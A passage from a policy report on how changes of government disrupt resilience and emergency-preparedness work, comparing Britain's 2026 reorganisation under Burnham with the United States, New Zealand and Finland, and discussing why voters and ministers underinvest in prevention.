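### The end of the science and technology department

Burnham's larger change was to break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created only three years earlier. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes how its work on artificial intelligence went to three places:

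- The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet took the AI Security Institute and a task force to support the prime minister.
- The business department took the adoption of AI, preparedness for it, and frontier and emerging technologies.
- The culture department, with "digital" added to its name, took the government's AI incubator, which builds AI tools for public services. It also took the Government Digital Service and full oversight of the communications regulator, Ofcom.

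Kanishka Narayan, previously the junior minister for AI, now attends cabinet, but Ball could not establish how much of this work he would oversee day to day.

Ministers argued for the change at the time on the grounds that technology affects every department, so a separate ministry risks isolating it. The institute may also gain from being close to the prime minister. Ball notes that the Government Digital Service did its best early work when the Cabinet Office backed it and it could get reluctant departments to comply. He also quotes a former Institute for Government director who said the abolished department had problems including low morale and constant restructuring.

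The case against the reorganisation is mostly about lost time and broken relationships. One consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Another, Rachel Coldicutt, said that people in technology policy would have to talk to three times as many officials as before and rebuild their relationships. Both predictions date from the first ten days, and one is anonymous, so they are not evidence of how long the disruption lasted. But the disruption they describe is familiar from other reorganisations, and it is greatest for subjects where few officials have the expertise.

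The department was also responsible for much besides AI. In 2023 it had published a policy on keeping the country running if satellite navigation and timing signals fail. All 13 sectors of critical infrastructure use these signals. It was also paying for a laboratory to test the security of telecoms equipment. A severe solar storm or a major cyber attack would have tested this work, and in July 2026 the officials responsible for it were waiting to learn which ministry they worked for.

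The Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011) is the public list of which department leads on which emergency. Its latest revision is dated 26 November 2026, four months after the reorganisation. If there was no revision in between, the list still showed the old arrangement of departments that autumn.

The campaign and the transport strategy both came from departments that Burnham had kept. They are therefore weak evidence about what happens to resilience work when a prime minister breaks up the department that does it.

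### Delays with no transition behind them

The guidance for lead departments is the strongest evidence that not every problem can be blamed on changes of government. The government refused Hallett's request to abolish the lead-department model. Instead it offered a stronger role for the Cabinet Office and a document setting out what each lead department must do, from identifying a risk to recovering from an emergency. In July 2025 the government promised this document by the end of the year. The Cabinet Office added that departments would have to explain in their annual reports how they were meeting their responsibilities.

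The original deadline for the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) passed while Starmer was still in office. In July 2026, also before Burnham took over, the Cabinet Office set a new date of autumn 2026. It published the document on 26 November, almost 11 months after the original deadline. The transition did not cause this delay or prevent the department from meeting its second deadline.

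The government never explained the delay, but the task had grown. It had originally promised guidance on catastrophic risks only. By June 2025 officials had folded that guidance into a broader document for all lead departments, and planned to add new guidance on using scientific advice. McFadden's departure in September 2025 and the merger of the two central units that year may have slowed things further, since both moved responsibility to different people, though neither was a change of government. The delay may have mattered less inside government than it appears from outside. The published file is labelled "Version 2", and the Cabinet Office had called the coming document a "refreshed" set, so departments may already have been using an earlier one.

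The pandemic strategy appeared in March 2026, late by one government target but on time by another. On 8 July 2025 the UK Government said it aimed to publish the strategy that autumn, after taking in the first findings from Exercise PEGASUS. This was always optimistic, because the exercise was due to run until November. In the Action Plan, published the same day, the Cabinet Office allowed itself 12 months. Whether the strategy counts as stalled therefore depends on which target is used.

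Two smaller cases fit the same pattern. The local pilots began in April 2025 and were initially due to run for two years, but 15 months later one area was still recruiting its chief resilience officer. The government also planned a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office described a home defence exercise for 2027 but none for 2026, so the programme may have missed its first year.

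Within a government, work slipped because a document grew, a post was hard to fill or a date was unrealistic. Changes around a transition were more often to things that a prime minister controls directly: the strategy's title and time horizon, the date of a publicity campaign and the list of departments. The public survey and the forum don't fit this pattern neatly, and the forum was probably delayed in both ways.

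There are too few cases to calculate a rate, and the published record is biased because it can miss promises that were dropped. The annual reports measure progress against the current government's plan. After Labour replaced the Framework, officials no longer had to account for each promise in it, so a promise that nobody carried over could disappear without ever being reported as late. The Cabinet Office's planned expert panels will not fill this gap because their job does not include checking what happened to the 2022 promises.

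## Does the same thing happen in other countries?

In January 2025 Finland and the United States each published a national resilience strategy. Finland's was the fifth edition of a document that dates from 2003. The Biden administration issued the American one in its last weeks, and two months later Donald Trump ordered officials to write another. New Zealand's experience was closer to Britain's. The country has permanent officials, but the coalition that took office in November 2023 abandoned an emergency management bill that the previous government had introduced that June.

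Of these countries, the United States, which replaces its senior officials with each president, loses the most, and the one with broad coalitions keeps the most, as one would expect. But changes of government don't explain every loss or delay. Several of the American losses happened in the middle of a presidency, and New Zealand's reform was already years late when the government changed.

### The American pandemic offices

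The US National Security Council's staff coordinate foreign and security policy for the president. The Obama administration added a directorate for global health security and biodefense in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The directorate survived the change of party in January 2017, and the Trump administration put Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer in charge of it. In May 2018, a month after becoming national security adviser, John Bolton merged it into a directorate that also covered weapons proliferation, and Ziemer left. The merger followed the change of adviser much more closely than the change of president, although critics often describe it, accurately, as Trump closing an Obama project.

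Former officials disagree about whether closing the directorate did harm. Beth Cameron, who led it under Obama, argued in the Washington Post in March 2020 that the closure had slowed the response to Covid-19. Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that combining related expertise had made the work stronger. Each was defending their own unit, much as British ministers praised both the splitting and the merging of the Cabinet Office's resilience staff. Biden restored a separate directorate in January 2021.

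Congress then tried to make a pandemic office permanent. The bipartisan PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022 required the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate the many federal agencies that deal with outbreaks. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office peaked at 15 employees in 2024, while one of its former leaders, writing for Think Global Health, put the team at more than 20.

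Goodman reports in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* that the office ran regular meetings between agencies until 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to the presidency. His administration inherited six staff members, all of whom had left by the end of June. Most of the team must therefore have left before or at the handover.

Accounts differ on who was in charge afterwards. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* describes the relief among infectious disease experts in February 2025, when reports named Gerald Parker, a biosecurity specialist, as the office's new head. Think Global Health's contributor says he never took that job and instead ran the National Security Council's biosecurity directorate. He resigned in July 2025, leaving both the office and the directorate empty.

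The White House says three of its policy councils handle pandemic preparedness together, so an empty office doesn't mean that nobody is doing the work. That may be right, but the delay to one of Trump's own policies suggests otherwise. In 2025 he signed an order restricting research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days for new guidelines. None had come out by July 2026. A former official told NOTUS that the people working on the guidelines "keep turning over". This is one anonymous opinion, and the difficulty of the subject could also explain the delay. A lack of political backing probably doesn't, because the president wanted the policy.

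The office's staff had also written a playbook for responding to outbreaks, which passed to the National Security Council when they left. One former official thought the administration had consulted it but didn't know how closely anyone was following it. American Oversight (2026), a campaign group that investigates the administration, said it was unclear which plans were guiding the federal government, and filed requests for the records.

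In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House put Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, in charge of the office. She was its only official. Rachel Idowu, a career epidemiologist, returned to the National Security Council at about the same time. In mid-November, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as director and the post of global health security coordinator as vacant.

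Around the start of December, the health secretary made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration. CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* does not mention the pandemic office, so it is unclear from the article whether she still directs it. She may now be running both the office and one of the country's largest regulators, or the office may have lost its director after five months.

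### The American resilience strategy

Biden's National Resilience Strategy had almost no time to take effect before Trump ordered a new one. Executive Order 14239, which Trump signed on 18 March 2025, gave the national security adviser 90 days to publish it. The order aimed to give states, local governments and individuals a larger part in preparedness. It also called for a national risk register, something Britain has had since 2008.

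The 90-day deadline passed in mid-June 2025. There is no clear public sign that the White House met it or has published the strategy since. The adviser responsible, Mike Waltz, left the post on 1 May, about halfway through the 90 days. Marco Rubio took over while remaining secretary of state, and the White House then cut the council's staff sharply. Any of these changes could have delayed the strategy, and all of them came after the transition.

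Trump could cancel Biden's strategy with a signature, but he needed officials to write a new one. In Britain, by contrast, Labour kept the outstanding commitments in the Conservatives' framework under review while officials drafted the Resilience Action Plan.

### The American AI institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at Biden's direction, to assess the risks of advanced AI systems. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations", but much of the work continued. The center would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their systems for risks involving cyber attacks and biological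 and chemical weapons. It also gained a duty to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

A new name alone is weak evidence of a break. Britain's Labour government had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute four months earlier, without any change of government.

The center's leadership changed later. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, but replaced him with Chris Fall, a former energy department official, while Burns was still joining. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes an official saying only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he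 had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department's April announcement had called him simply the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become head of the center's parent institute three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but still had not done so on 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

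By then the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

It had also moved closer to the president. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would work under Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff were by then reporting informally to a White House office. Supporters hope the change will bring more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the administration or the industry.

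Andy Burnham's government did something similar in July 2026, when it moved the British institute to the new office around the prime minister. The risk is that such a body comes to depend on a few people. Cairncross, one of the two men the American officials were to work under, had left the US government by November.

The 2025 transition explains the center's first new name and some of its new duties. But the center also had three leaders between April and July 2026, under the same president and commerce secretary. The American custom of changing officials with the president doesn't explain that turnover, since these leaders were Trump's own appointees.

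### New Zealand's emergency management bill

New Zealand responds to disasters under the Civil Defence Emergency Management Act 2002. In 2017 Better Responses, a government review, recommended changes but acknowledged that many were not new and that earlier progress had been "patchy or slow". The Labour-led government that took office that October did not introduce an Emergency Management Bill until June 2023.

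Labour lost the election four months later. In 2024 the new coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First dropped the bill. Ministers wanted to write another that took account of an inquiry into the response to the storms of early 2023, including Cyclone Gabrielle. They introduced the Emergency Management Bill (No 2) in late 2025. The change of government therefore delayed the legislation by roughly two and a half years, compared with the more than five years that passed between the review and Labour's bill.

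The coalition had a reasonable case for starting again, because the storm inquiry reported after Labour had drafted its bill. Starmer's government made much the same case when it replaced the Conservative framework after two inquiries. But Tombs, Lawrence and Bell, who work on climate adaptation, were disappointed by the coalition's bill. In *Perpetuating Disasters* (2026), they point out that it does not contain the words "climate", "adaptation" or "relocation". One could argue that a law on emergencies should leave climate adaptation to other laws. The coalition had promised to connect the two in a separate adaptation framework, which it had not yet written.

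When that article came out in May 2026, the second bill was still awaiting reform-minded changes and a final vote, and a general election was due in November. In New Zealand, a bill that has not passed lapses when Parliament dissolves, though the next Parliament can vote to revive it. Introducing the bill therefore did not guarantee that the 2017 reforms would become law.

The coalition also dismantled a fund for resilience to natural hazards. Tombs and colleagues cite an estimate that central and local government spend 97% of their natural hazards money on response and recovery and only 3% on reducing risk beforehand.

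They also compared the official reviews of earthquakes, fires and storms since 2016, a period with governments led by both main parties. The same problems kept appearing: unclear responsibilities, outdated laws, scattered expertise and local authorities without enough resources. Several review teams said outright that they were repeating earlier recommendations. This suggests that officials and reviewers remembered the lessons but lacked the power or money to act on them, so "institutional amnesia", the term Tombs and colleagues use for this pattern, does not quite fit. A lack of power or money is also why the work from Exercise Cygnus stayed unfinished in Britain.

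### A briefing that belongs to officials

Unlike Britain, New Zealand has a law that since 2020 has required the heads of government departments to publish a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years. They write it independently of ministers, so a new government cannot simply stop publication.

New Zealand published the latest report on this subject, *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards*, in 2025. In the foreword, the heads of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Ministry for the Environment wrote that the commitment to resilience "must transcend political cycles". The report covers the 14 hazards on the national risk register but leaves out 11 security threats, including disruption from artificial intelligence and biotechnology.

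New Zealand's Alpine Fault, which runs along the South Island, has a 75% chance of rupturing within 50 years, probably in an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The country holds an election at least every three years. If the risk is the same every year, there is only about an 8% chance that the earthquake will happen during any given three-year term.

However, the briefing is a discussion document, and officials say it is not government policy. They began it for the National Hazards Board, a group of senior officials, but the government had replaced the board with new arrangements by the time they published it in November 2025. People can still read the warning and the options for acting on it after the next election, but nobody has to choose any of those options.

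### Finland's five editions

The Finnish strategy began in 2003 as the Strategy for Securing the Functions Vital to Society. Ministers renamed it the Security Strategy for Society in 2010 but kept its basic method. The strategy lists what the country must be able to do in any crisis, such as leading the state, supplying energy and caring for the population, and gives each ministry its own tasks.

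| Edition | Prime minister | Parties in government |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Matti Vanhanen | Centre, Social Democrats, Swedish People's Party |
| 2006 | Matti Vanhanen | Centre, Social Democrats, Swedish People's Party |
| 2010 | Mari Kiviniemi | Centre, National Coalition, Greens, Swedish People's Party |
| 2017 | Juha Sipilä | Centre, National Coalition, Blue Reform |
| 2025 | Petteri Orpo | National Coalition, Finns Party, Swedish People's Party, Christian Democrats |

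Finland kept its strategy even though its prime ministers changed as often as Britain's. Each country had eight between the first edition of the Finnish strategy and the fifth, and no Finnish party was in government for all five editions.

Finland differs in that every coalition formed after an election since 2003 has included at least one party from the previous government. A new prime minister who wanted to scrap the strategy would usually have to persuade a coalition partner that had recently helped run it. In Britain and New Zealand, a change of governing party can replace every minister at once.

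Finland's officials also provide continuity when governments change. The Security Committee, set up in 2013, brings together the permanent heads of the ministries and the leaders of agencies such as the police and border guard. It helps to prepare the strategy and monitors how ministries carry it out. Each ministry also has a head of preparedness, who works for its top official, and these heads meet regularly. British lead departments have people who do similar work, but they form a less visible group across the government.

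Finland also trains its elite together. Since 1961 the armed forces have run national defence courses that last about three and a half weeks. Politicians, including members of parliament from government and opposition parties, attend by invitation alongside officials, business leaders, journalists and others. A politician who becomes a minister may therefore already know the system and some of the people in it.

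Wilton Park's *Strengthening national resilience* (2026), a report of a roundtable held in May 2026 with the British Foreign Policy Group, describes Finland's preparedness as constant rather than exceptional. The participants were looking for lessons for Britain, and the report describes Finland's methods without counting the commitments Finland kept or missed. Like the British record, a list of a strategy's editions shows only that governments kept publishing it.

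Finland's system shows some signs of weakness. More than seven years separated the last two editions of its strategy, a period that included Covid-19, the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Finland's entry into NATO. In 2020 the National Emergency Supply Agency, which maintains Finland's reserves with help from a special fund, could open stockpiles that many countries didn't have. But it also bought masks that turned out to be unfit for hospital use, and its chief executive lost his job.

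### Is it the institutions or the border?

A sceptic would say that Finland's agreement on preparation and its committees and courses both come from the threat of Russia. The two countries share a border of more than 1,300 kilometres, and Russia invaded in 1939. Finnish politicians don't need a strategy document to know why preparation matters, and a party that proposed to abandon it would lose votes. On this view, a country without such a neighbour could copy the committees and courses and get very little.

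Sweden's history supports this. It had permanent officials and a political culture that values compromise, but its governments largely wound down its extensive Cold War civil defence system once the Soviet threat had gone. They resumed planning in 2015, after Russia had annexed Crimea. Wilton Park groups Sweden with Denmark as countries that started building their preparedness later. It groups Estonia with Finland, both of which border Russia, as examples of investment over decades.

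But Finland kept its system through the 1990s and 2000s, when most of Europe thought war unlikely, and published the first two editions of its strategy in that period. This suggests that its institutions helped a cautious country stay cautious when the danger looked remote. It doesn't prove that they were the reason, because Finland still bordered Russia.

New Zealand does not fit the simplest version of the threat explanation, because its governments postponed reform even though its hazards were highly visible. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Ministry for the Environment, natural hazards had affected the lives of more than half of all New Zealanders in the previous three years.

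One reason may be that floods and earthquakes do not unite people the way a hostile neighbour does. Preventing flood damage often means stopping people from building on particular land or asking them to leave it, so the burden falls on identifiable voters. Covid-19 was also highly visible, but it left Americans divided over whether the government had done too little or too much. The important factor seems to be agreement about the threat and what to do about it.

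That makes Finland a less useful model for extreme risks. Many of these, such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic accident with advanced AI, have never happened, so governments preparing for them can't rely on public memory. Those governments may need institutions more than Finland does, while having less agreement to build them on.

### Agreement between parties

If other countries can copy any part of Finland's example, it is most plausibly the agreement between parties. A party that helped write a strategy has less reason to call it a failure when it takes office, and its own record suffers if the work stops.

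Members of both parties voted for the law that created the American pandemic office, but none of them had to staff it afterwards, and that single agreement achieved little. Finnish parties have to agree repeatedly, because each new coalition inherits work that one of its member parties was recently responsible for.

Britain could create some of this overlap without coalitions. Ministers could brief opposition parties on the classified risk assessment, invite their spokespeople to national exercises, or ask a cross-party committee to review each strategy before it expires. These steps would cost little, but nobody has shown that they prevent stalls. They would also be difficult because, according to Wilton Park, Britain no longer has a cross-party consensus on national security.

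Agreement between parties also has drawbacks. Parties usually find it easiest to agree on a document that doesn't commit them to spending anything. They can also agree on a mistake. British governments led by both main parties planned for the wrong pandemic, and no transition before 2020 brought in ministers who seriously questioned the plans. If a strategy survives every election, governments need another way to find its errors, such as the outside experts and challenge team that the Cabinet Office has begun to use.

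### Comparing like with like

Comparing these three countries can't show which protection works best. They differ in size, voting systems, wealth, neighbours and the kinds of disaster they face, so almost any difference in their records has several possible explanations. They are also familiar examples, and commentators usually mention Finland because its preparations look good. Commentators would rarely mention a country with broad coalitions and poor preparations, though it would be just as informative.

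The evidence is uneven too. Britain's failures are well known because of Baroness Hallett's inquiry. Reporters uncovered most of the American ones, often from former officials who were unhappy about leaving. The evidence on Finland comes mainly from official strategies and admiring visitors, and an inquiry with Hallett's powers might well find unfinished tasks there.

Still, New Zealand's experience shows that permanent officials are not enough to save a bill, a fund or a board when ministers want something else. They are better at preserving knowledge, for example through the long-term briefing. The United States has trouble preserving knowledge when governments change.

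The best evidence on whether a legal requirement keeps an office staffed comes from two small offices inside the White House. Congress had required the pandemic preparedness office by law, while the biosecurity directorate existed only because a president wanted it. Both worked on the same subject under the same president, so they avoid most of the differences that make countries hard to compare. Both were empty by the end of July 2025, and a year later each had one new official. The law gave critics a stronger argument that the pandemic office's vacancy was wrong, but it didn't get the post filled any sooner.

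## Why do new governments let inherited preparations slip?

Inherited preparations often slip, even though hardly any politician campaigns against preparing for disasters. The usual explanation, which good evidence supports, is that voters don't reward preparation. But this applies to every government, including the one that wrote the plan. The effect of a change of government also depends on who gets the credit for a plan and how outgoing ministers hand over to their successors.

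### What voters reward

The best-known evidence is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared federal disaster spending with election results in about 3,100 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The study separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. It tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the county received more money, allowing for the county's usual leanings, the party's previous vote there, the disaster damage and anything that affected the whole country in that election.

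Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes. This was true even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the lack of effect was probably not because the benefits arrived under a later president.

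Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, didn't win votes either, but payments to individuals did. Voters may therefore be responding more to whether they receive the money themselves than to whether governments act before or after a disaster.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Nationally, damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra spending would avoid about $49 million of damage and cost $6.7 million. That is $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle. To include later cycles, they assumed that protection wears out at 6% a year and discounted future savings by 4% a year, which gave a total of about $15 per dollar.

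The often-quoted $15 is a rough figure. The standard error of the $7.37 estimate implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13, before any later savings. The $15 is also an average, and the next dollar would have saved less if officials had already chosen the most useful projects. Even at the low end of the range, preparedness looks worth paying for.

US federal spending was in line with what voters rewarded. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief grew partly because criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims.

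Malhotra later used the same finding in Good Authority to help explain why the United States was poorly equipped for a pandemic. This explanation is plausible but goes beyond the data, which covered natural disasters. In 95% of cases, a county had suffered at least one damaging event in the three years before an election. Voters have far less experience to help them judge preparations for extreme risks.

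### Do voters really dislike prevention?

Healy and Malhotra studied votes, but surveys of Americans' opinions gave a very different result. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after public attention to Covid-19 had faded. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

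They also asked people how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more disaster spending, and in others had refused to do so. Increasing spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing spending on relief.

People may not vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums. Eleven cases are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, and legislators presumably avoid holding votes they expect to lose. But the results make it hard to argue that voters are hostile to prevention.

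The two studies can be reconciled because survey respondents were told exactly what the governor had done, whereas in a real election hardly anyone knows that an official has renewed a contract for protective equipment. The preparedness spending that Healy and Malhotra examined came to less than $2 per person over three years, which is easy to miss.

Politicians may also underestimate how much the public values prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who expect no credit for prevention have little reason to publicise it, so voters are less likely to hear about it and reward them. Andy Burnham's reported reluctance to launch the household campaign would fit this pattern.

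If voters simply don't notice prevention, publicity should help, though it may help less in Britain if it comes from ministers. Participants in the Wilton Park roundtable heard that politicians of every party are among the least trusted people to speak about defence. They also thought that worries about the cost of living often crowded out defence and security.

### Underspending with sensible voters

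Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, explain underinvestment in prevention without assuming that voters are short-sighted. In their mathematical model, voters do not know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

Voters may punish a politician for doing more of what is good for them if they don't trust her motives. Gilens and colleagues cite the model among explanations based on mistrust, in which voters expect the government to waste prevention money or spend it corruptly. Suppose a minister doubles the budget for emergency stockpiles. Voters can't tell whether she is worried about a pandemic or wants to help a supplier, and without a pandemic they can't judge the stockpile by its results. If they vote against big spenders to be safe, even an honest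 minister will spend too little, because she doesn't want to look dishonest.

A model like this shows only that a pattern is possible, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that it is common. Respondents did not find the risk of misspent money an especially good reason to prefer relief, and they favoured the governor who spent more on prevention. However, the survey plainly described the governor's spending as prevention, so respondents had little reason to suspect the governor's motives.

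The remedy depends on the explanation. If voters don't notice prevention, ministers should publicise it. But if voters notice it and suspect waste, publicity could make things worse, and an independent check on the spending would do more good.

### The minister's arithmetic

An invented example shows how weak an individual minister's incentive is. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year and would cost the country £50 billion. A programme costing £100 million a year would cut that loss by a fifth, or £10 billion. On average, it would save £200 million a year (2% of £10 billion), twice its cost.

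If a minister stays for two years, the chance that no disaster happens in that time is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. So about 96% of such ministers would see the programme's cost but never its benefit.

| Time in post | Chance of no disaster | Cost of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 98% | £83 million |
| 2 years | 96% | £200 million |
| 5 years | 90% | £500 million |
| 20 years | 67% | £2 billion |
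| 50 years | 36% | £5 billion |

Recent British ministers in charge of resilience have stayed in the post for about ten months on average. Keeping them for a full five-year Parliament would help less than one might expect, because nine in ten would still leave without seeing the disaster.

Ministers who are in office when the disaster happens don't get much credit for the programme either. The public sees £40 billion of damage and blames them for it, but doesn't see the £10 billion of damage that the programme prevented. A minister who cancels the programme has £200 million over two years to spend on something people will notice. Cancelling adds £400 million to the expected losses over the same period, but there is a 96% chance that the disaster doesn't happen in that time and the decision looks harmless.

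The example assumes that everyone accepts the 2% figure, but the probability of an extreme risk is usually uncertain. At 1% a year the programme only breaks even, and at 0.5% it costs twice what it saves. A minister who believes the 0.5% figure has a good reason to cancel the programme. One who just wants to spend the money elsewhere can claim to believe it, and it could take decades to find out whether the figure was right.

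None of this is unique to new governments. The minister who launched the programme faced the same odds, but she had the benefit of announcing it, which her successor does not.

### Credit for new plans

A minister who continues an inherited plan takes on its costs and its missed deadlines, while the predecessor has already had the publicity. A new plan lets the minister start again with new deadlines. The government can even keep most of the old commitments under a new title, as Keir Starmer's did in 2025.

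Norris and Adam's *All Change*, published by the Institute for Government in 2017, is the standard account of this habit in Britain. It covers further education, regional government and industrial policy. Norris and Adam counted 28 major pieces of further education legislation in 30 years, led by 48 secretaries of state, and three industrial strategies in a decade.

Reinvention is expensive. Public Finance's *IfG counts cost of government policy changes* reports that the Institute for Government put the cost of creating a department at about £15 million in the first year and thought the longer-term disruption probably cost much more. In *Learning the lessons from Whitehall history*, the columnist Sue Cameron cites a Cabinet Office estimate that rehashing old policies cost as much as £500 million in all.

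We can't infer from these examples how often governments reinvent policy in general, because the institute chose three areas known for constant upheaval. The examples also don't show why governments replaced their policies. A minister may replace a policy to get the credit, or because it was failing. Norris said that the churn was "not simply a result of changes in government" and blamed a wider tendency to recreate policies instead of sticking with them. This fits the incentive to seek credit, because a minister who arrives in a reshuffle has almost as much reason to want a new plan as one who arrives after an election.

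Resilience may suffer less from rebranding than further education does, since few voters would notice a new resilience strategy. But few people would notice if ministers dropped one, either. Colleges and employers complain when a government changes the qualifications they use, while hardly anyone outside government would defend a committee on solar storms.

Prime ministers also have a reason to make changes quickly. LabourList's *So you want to be PM?* (2026), written by a former civil servant who worked under five prime ministers, observed that officials will accept almost any decision on a new leader's first day, but that this deference soon disappears. It therefore advised Labour's leadership hopefuls to start by restructuring the centre of government. Within four days of Burnham's arrival, Civil Service World's *Finally, an Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026) carried assessments of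 his new office.

This advice makes sense for someone taking over a centre of government that doesn't work, which is how the author saw Starmer's. It also puts inherited work at risk, because a new prime minister has the most power to abolish things when he knows least about them. In his first week, Boris Johnson accepted the proposal that ended the resilience sub-committee.

### Delays built into the handover

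Some delays come from the rules and habits of a handover, whatever the ministers want. Before a British general election, ministers stay in office but by custom avoid starting anything major or long-term that would commit the next government. This period usually lasts about six weeks, and officials can still respond to emergencies. Six weeks is short compared with a ten-year strategy, but if a plan is awaiting approval when the period begins, the decision may pass to new ministers who want to examine the plan themselves.

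New governments often let inherited preparations slip by starting with a review, which can cause a longer delay. Officials are reluctant to recruit staff or sign contracts for a programme that ministers might cancel in a few months, and local bodies wait to see what Whitehall decides. A review doesn't have to stop everything, since much of the practical work continued during Starmer's review of resilience. But ministers need to say clearly which work should carry on.

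By another convention, ministers don't normally see the internal papers of a previous government of a different party. This lets ministers and officials be frank without worrying that their opponents will soon read what they wrote. Officials keep the papers and can brief the new minister on the facts, so she can learn that a stockpile is half full, but perhaps not that her predecessor refused to pay for the rest, or why.

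The convention makes institutional memory depend heavily on officials. It is a plausible cause of repeated mistakes, but there is no well-documented case of a resilience commitment stalling because of it. It also has little effect when the prime minister changes but the governing party does not, as with Burnham's arrival.

### Changing prime minister between elections

Handovers within a party have a different problem, lack of time. In July 2026, two weeks before Burnham took office, Simon Case, cabinet secretary from 2020 to 2024, said that these handovers usually happen faster than those after an election and can be less predictable (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Manual update 'should codify' process for mid-term prime minister switches*).

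The Cabinet Manual is the government's guide to the laws and conventions that govern its work. Case said it was clear about access talks, the confidential meetings before a general election in which opposition parties discuss their plans with senior officials, but "silent" on mid-term transitions. Nation.Cymru's *UK Government guide to be updated for first time since 2011*, however, says the manual includes a process for changing prime minister mid-Parliament. The likely explanation is that the manual covers how the new prime minister is appointed but not how officials should help that person prepare, which was the subject of Case's complaint.

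In 2026 the people involved had to improvise. At the end of June, Eastern Eye's *From Starmer to Burnham* estimated that Burnham had three weeks to plan a government. Starmer allowed access talks. Kuenssberg's *The massive scramble behind the scenes before the new PM arrives* reports that the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, ran them and that Burnham attended with his chief of staff, James Purnell, and Louise Haigh. Haigh then became the cabinet minister responsible for resilience, so she had at least begun talking to senior officials before she took the job, but nobody has published what the talks covered.

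Case wanted the manual to apply the principles of pre-election talks to mid-term changes as far as possible. This seems worth doing and likely to need few resources. Officials could use the talks to give the incoming team a list of resilience commitments due in the next six months, naming the person responsible for each. But the manual doesn't bind ministers, as the Conservative peer Baroness Finn pointed out in Hansard's *Cabinet Manual* (2026).

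Civil Service World's *Why do we leave the most important handover in public life* (2026) went further than Case by calling for formal transition arrangements. The United States has had a law to support presidential transitions since 1963, but its pandemic office had still lost most of its staff by the time Donald Trump returned. Formal arrangements can ensure that someone offers the new team a briefing, but they can't make the team continue the work.

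Updating the manual has itself proved difficult. Witnesses told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that Gordon Brown commissioned it and David Cameron completed it, so it survived a change of party. Lord Sedwill had an update in progress when he was cabinet secretary, but it never appeared. He recalled that a great deal was happening at the time, with Brexit and other events. Starmer (2026) announced a new update on 2 June, seven weeks before he left office, so the work passed to Burnham. *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB* (Romeo, 2026) set out a plan to consult parliamentary committees on a draft that autumn and publish in early 2027.

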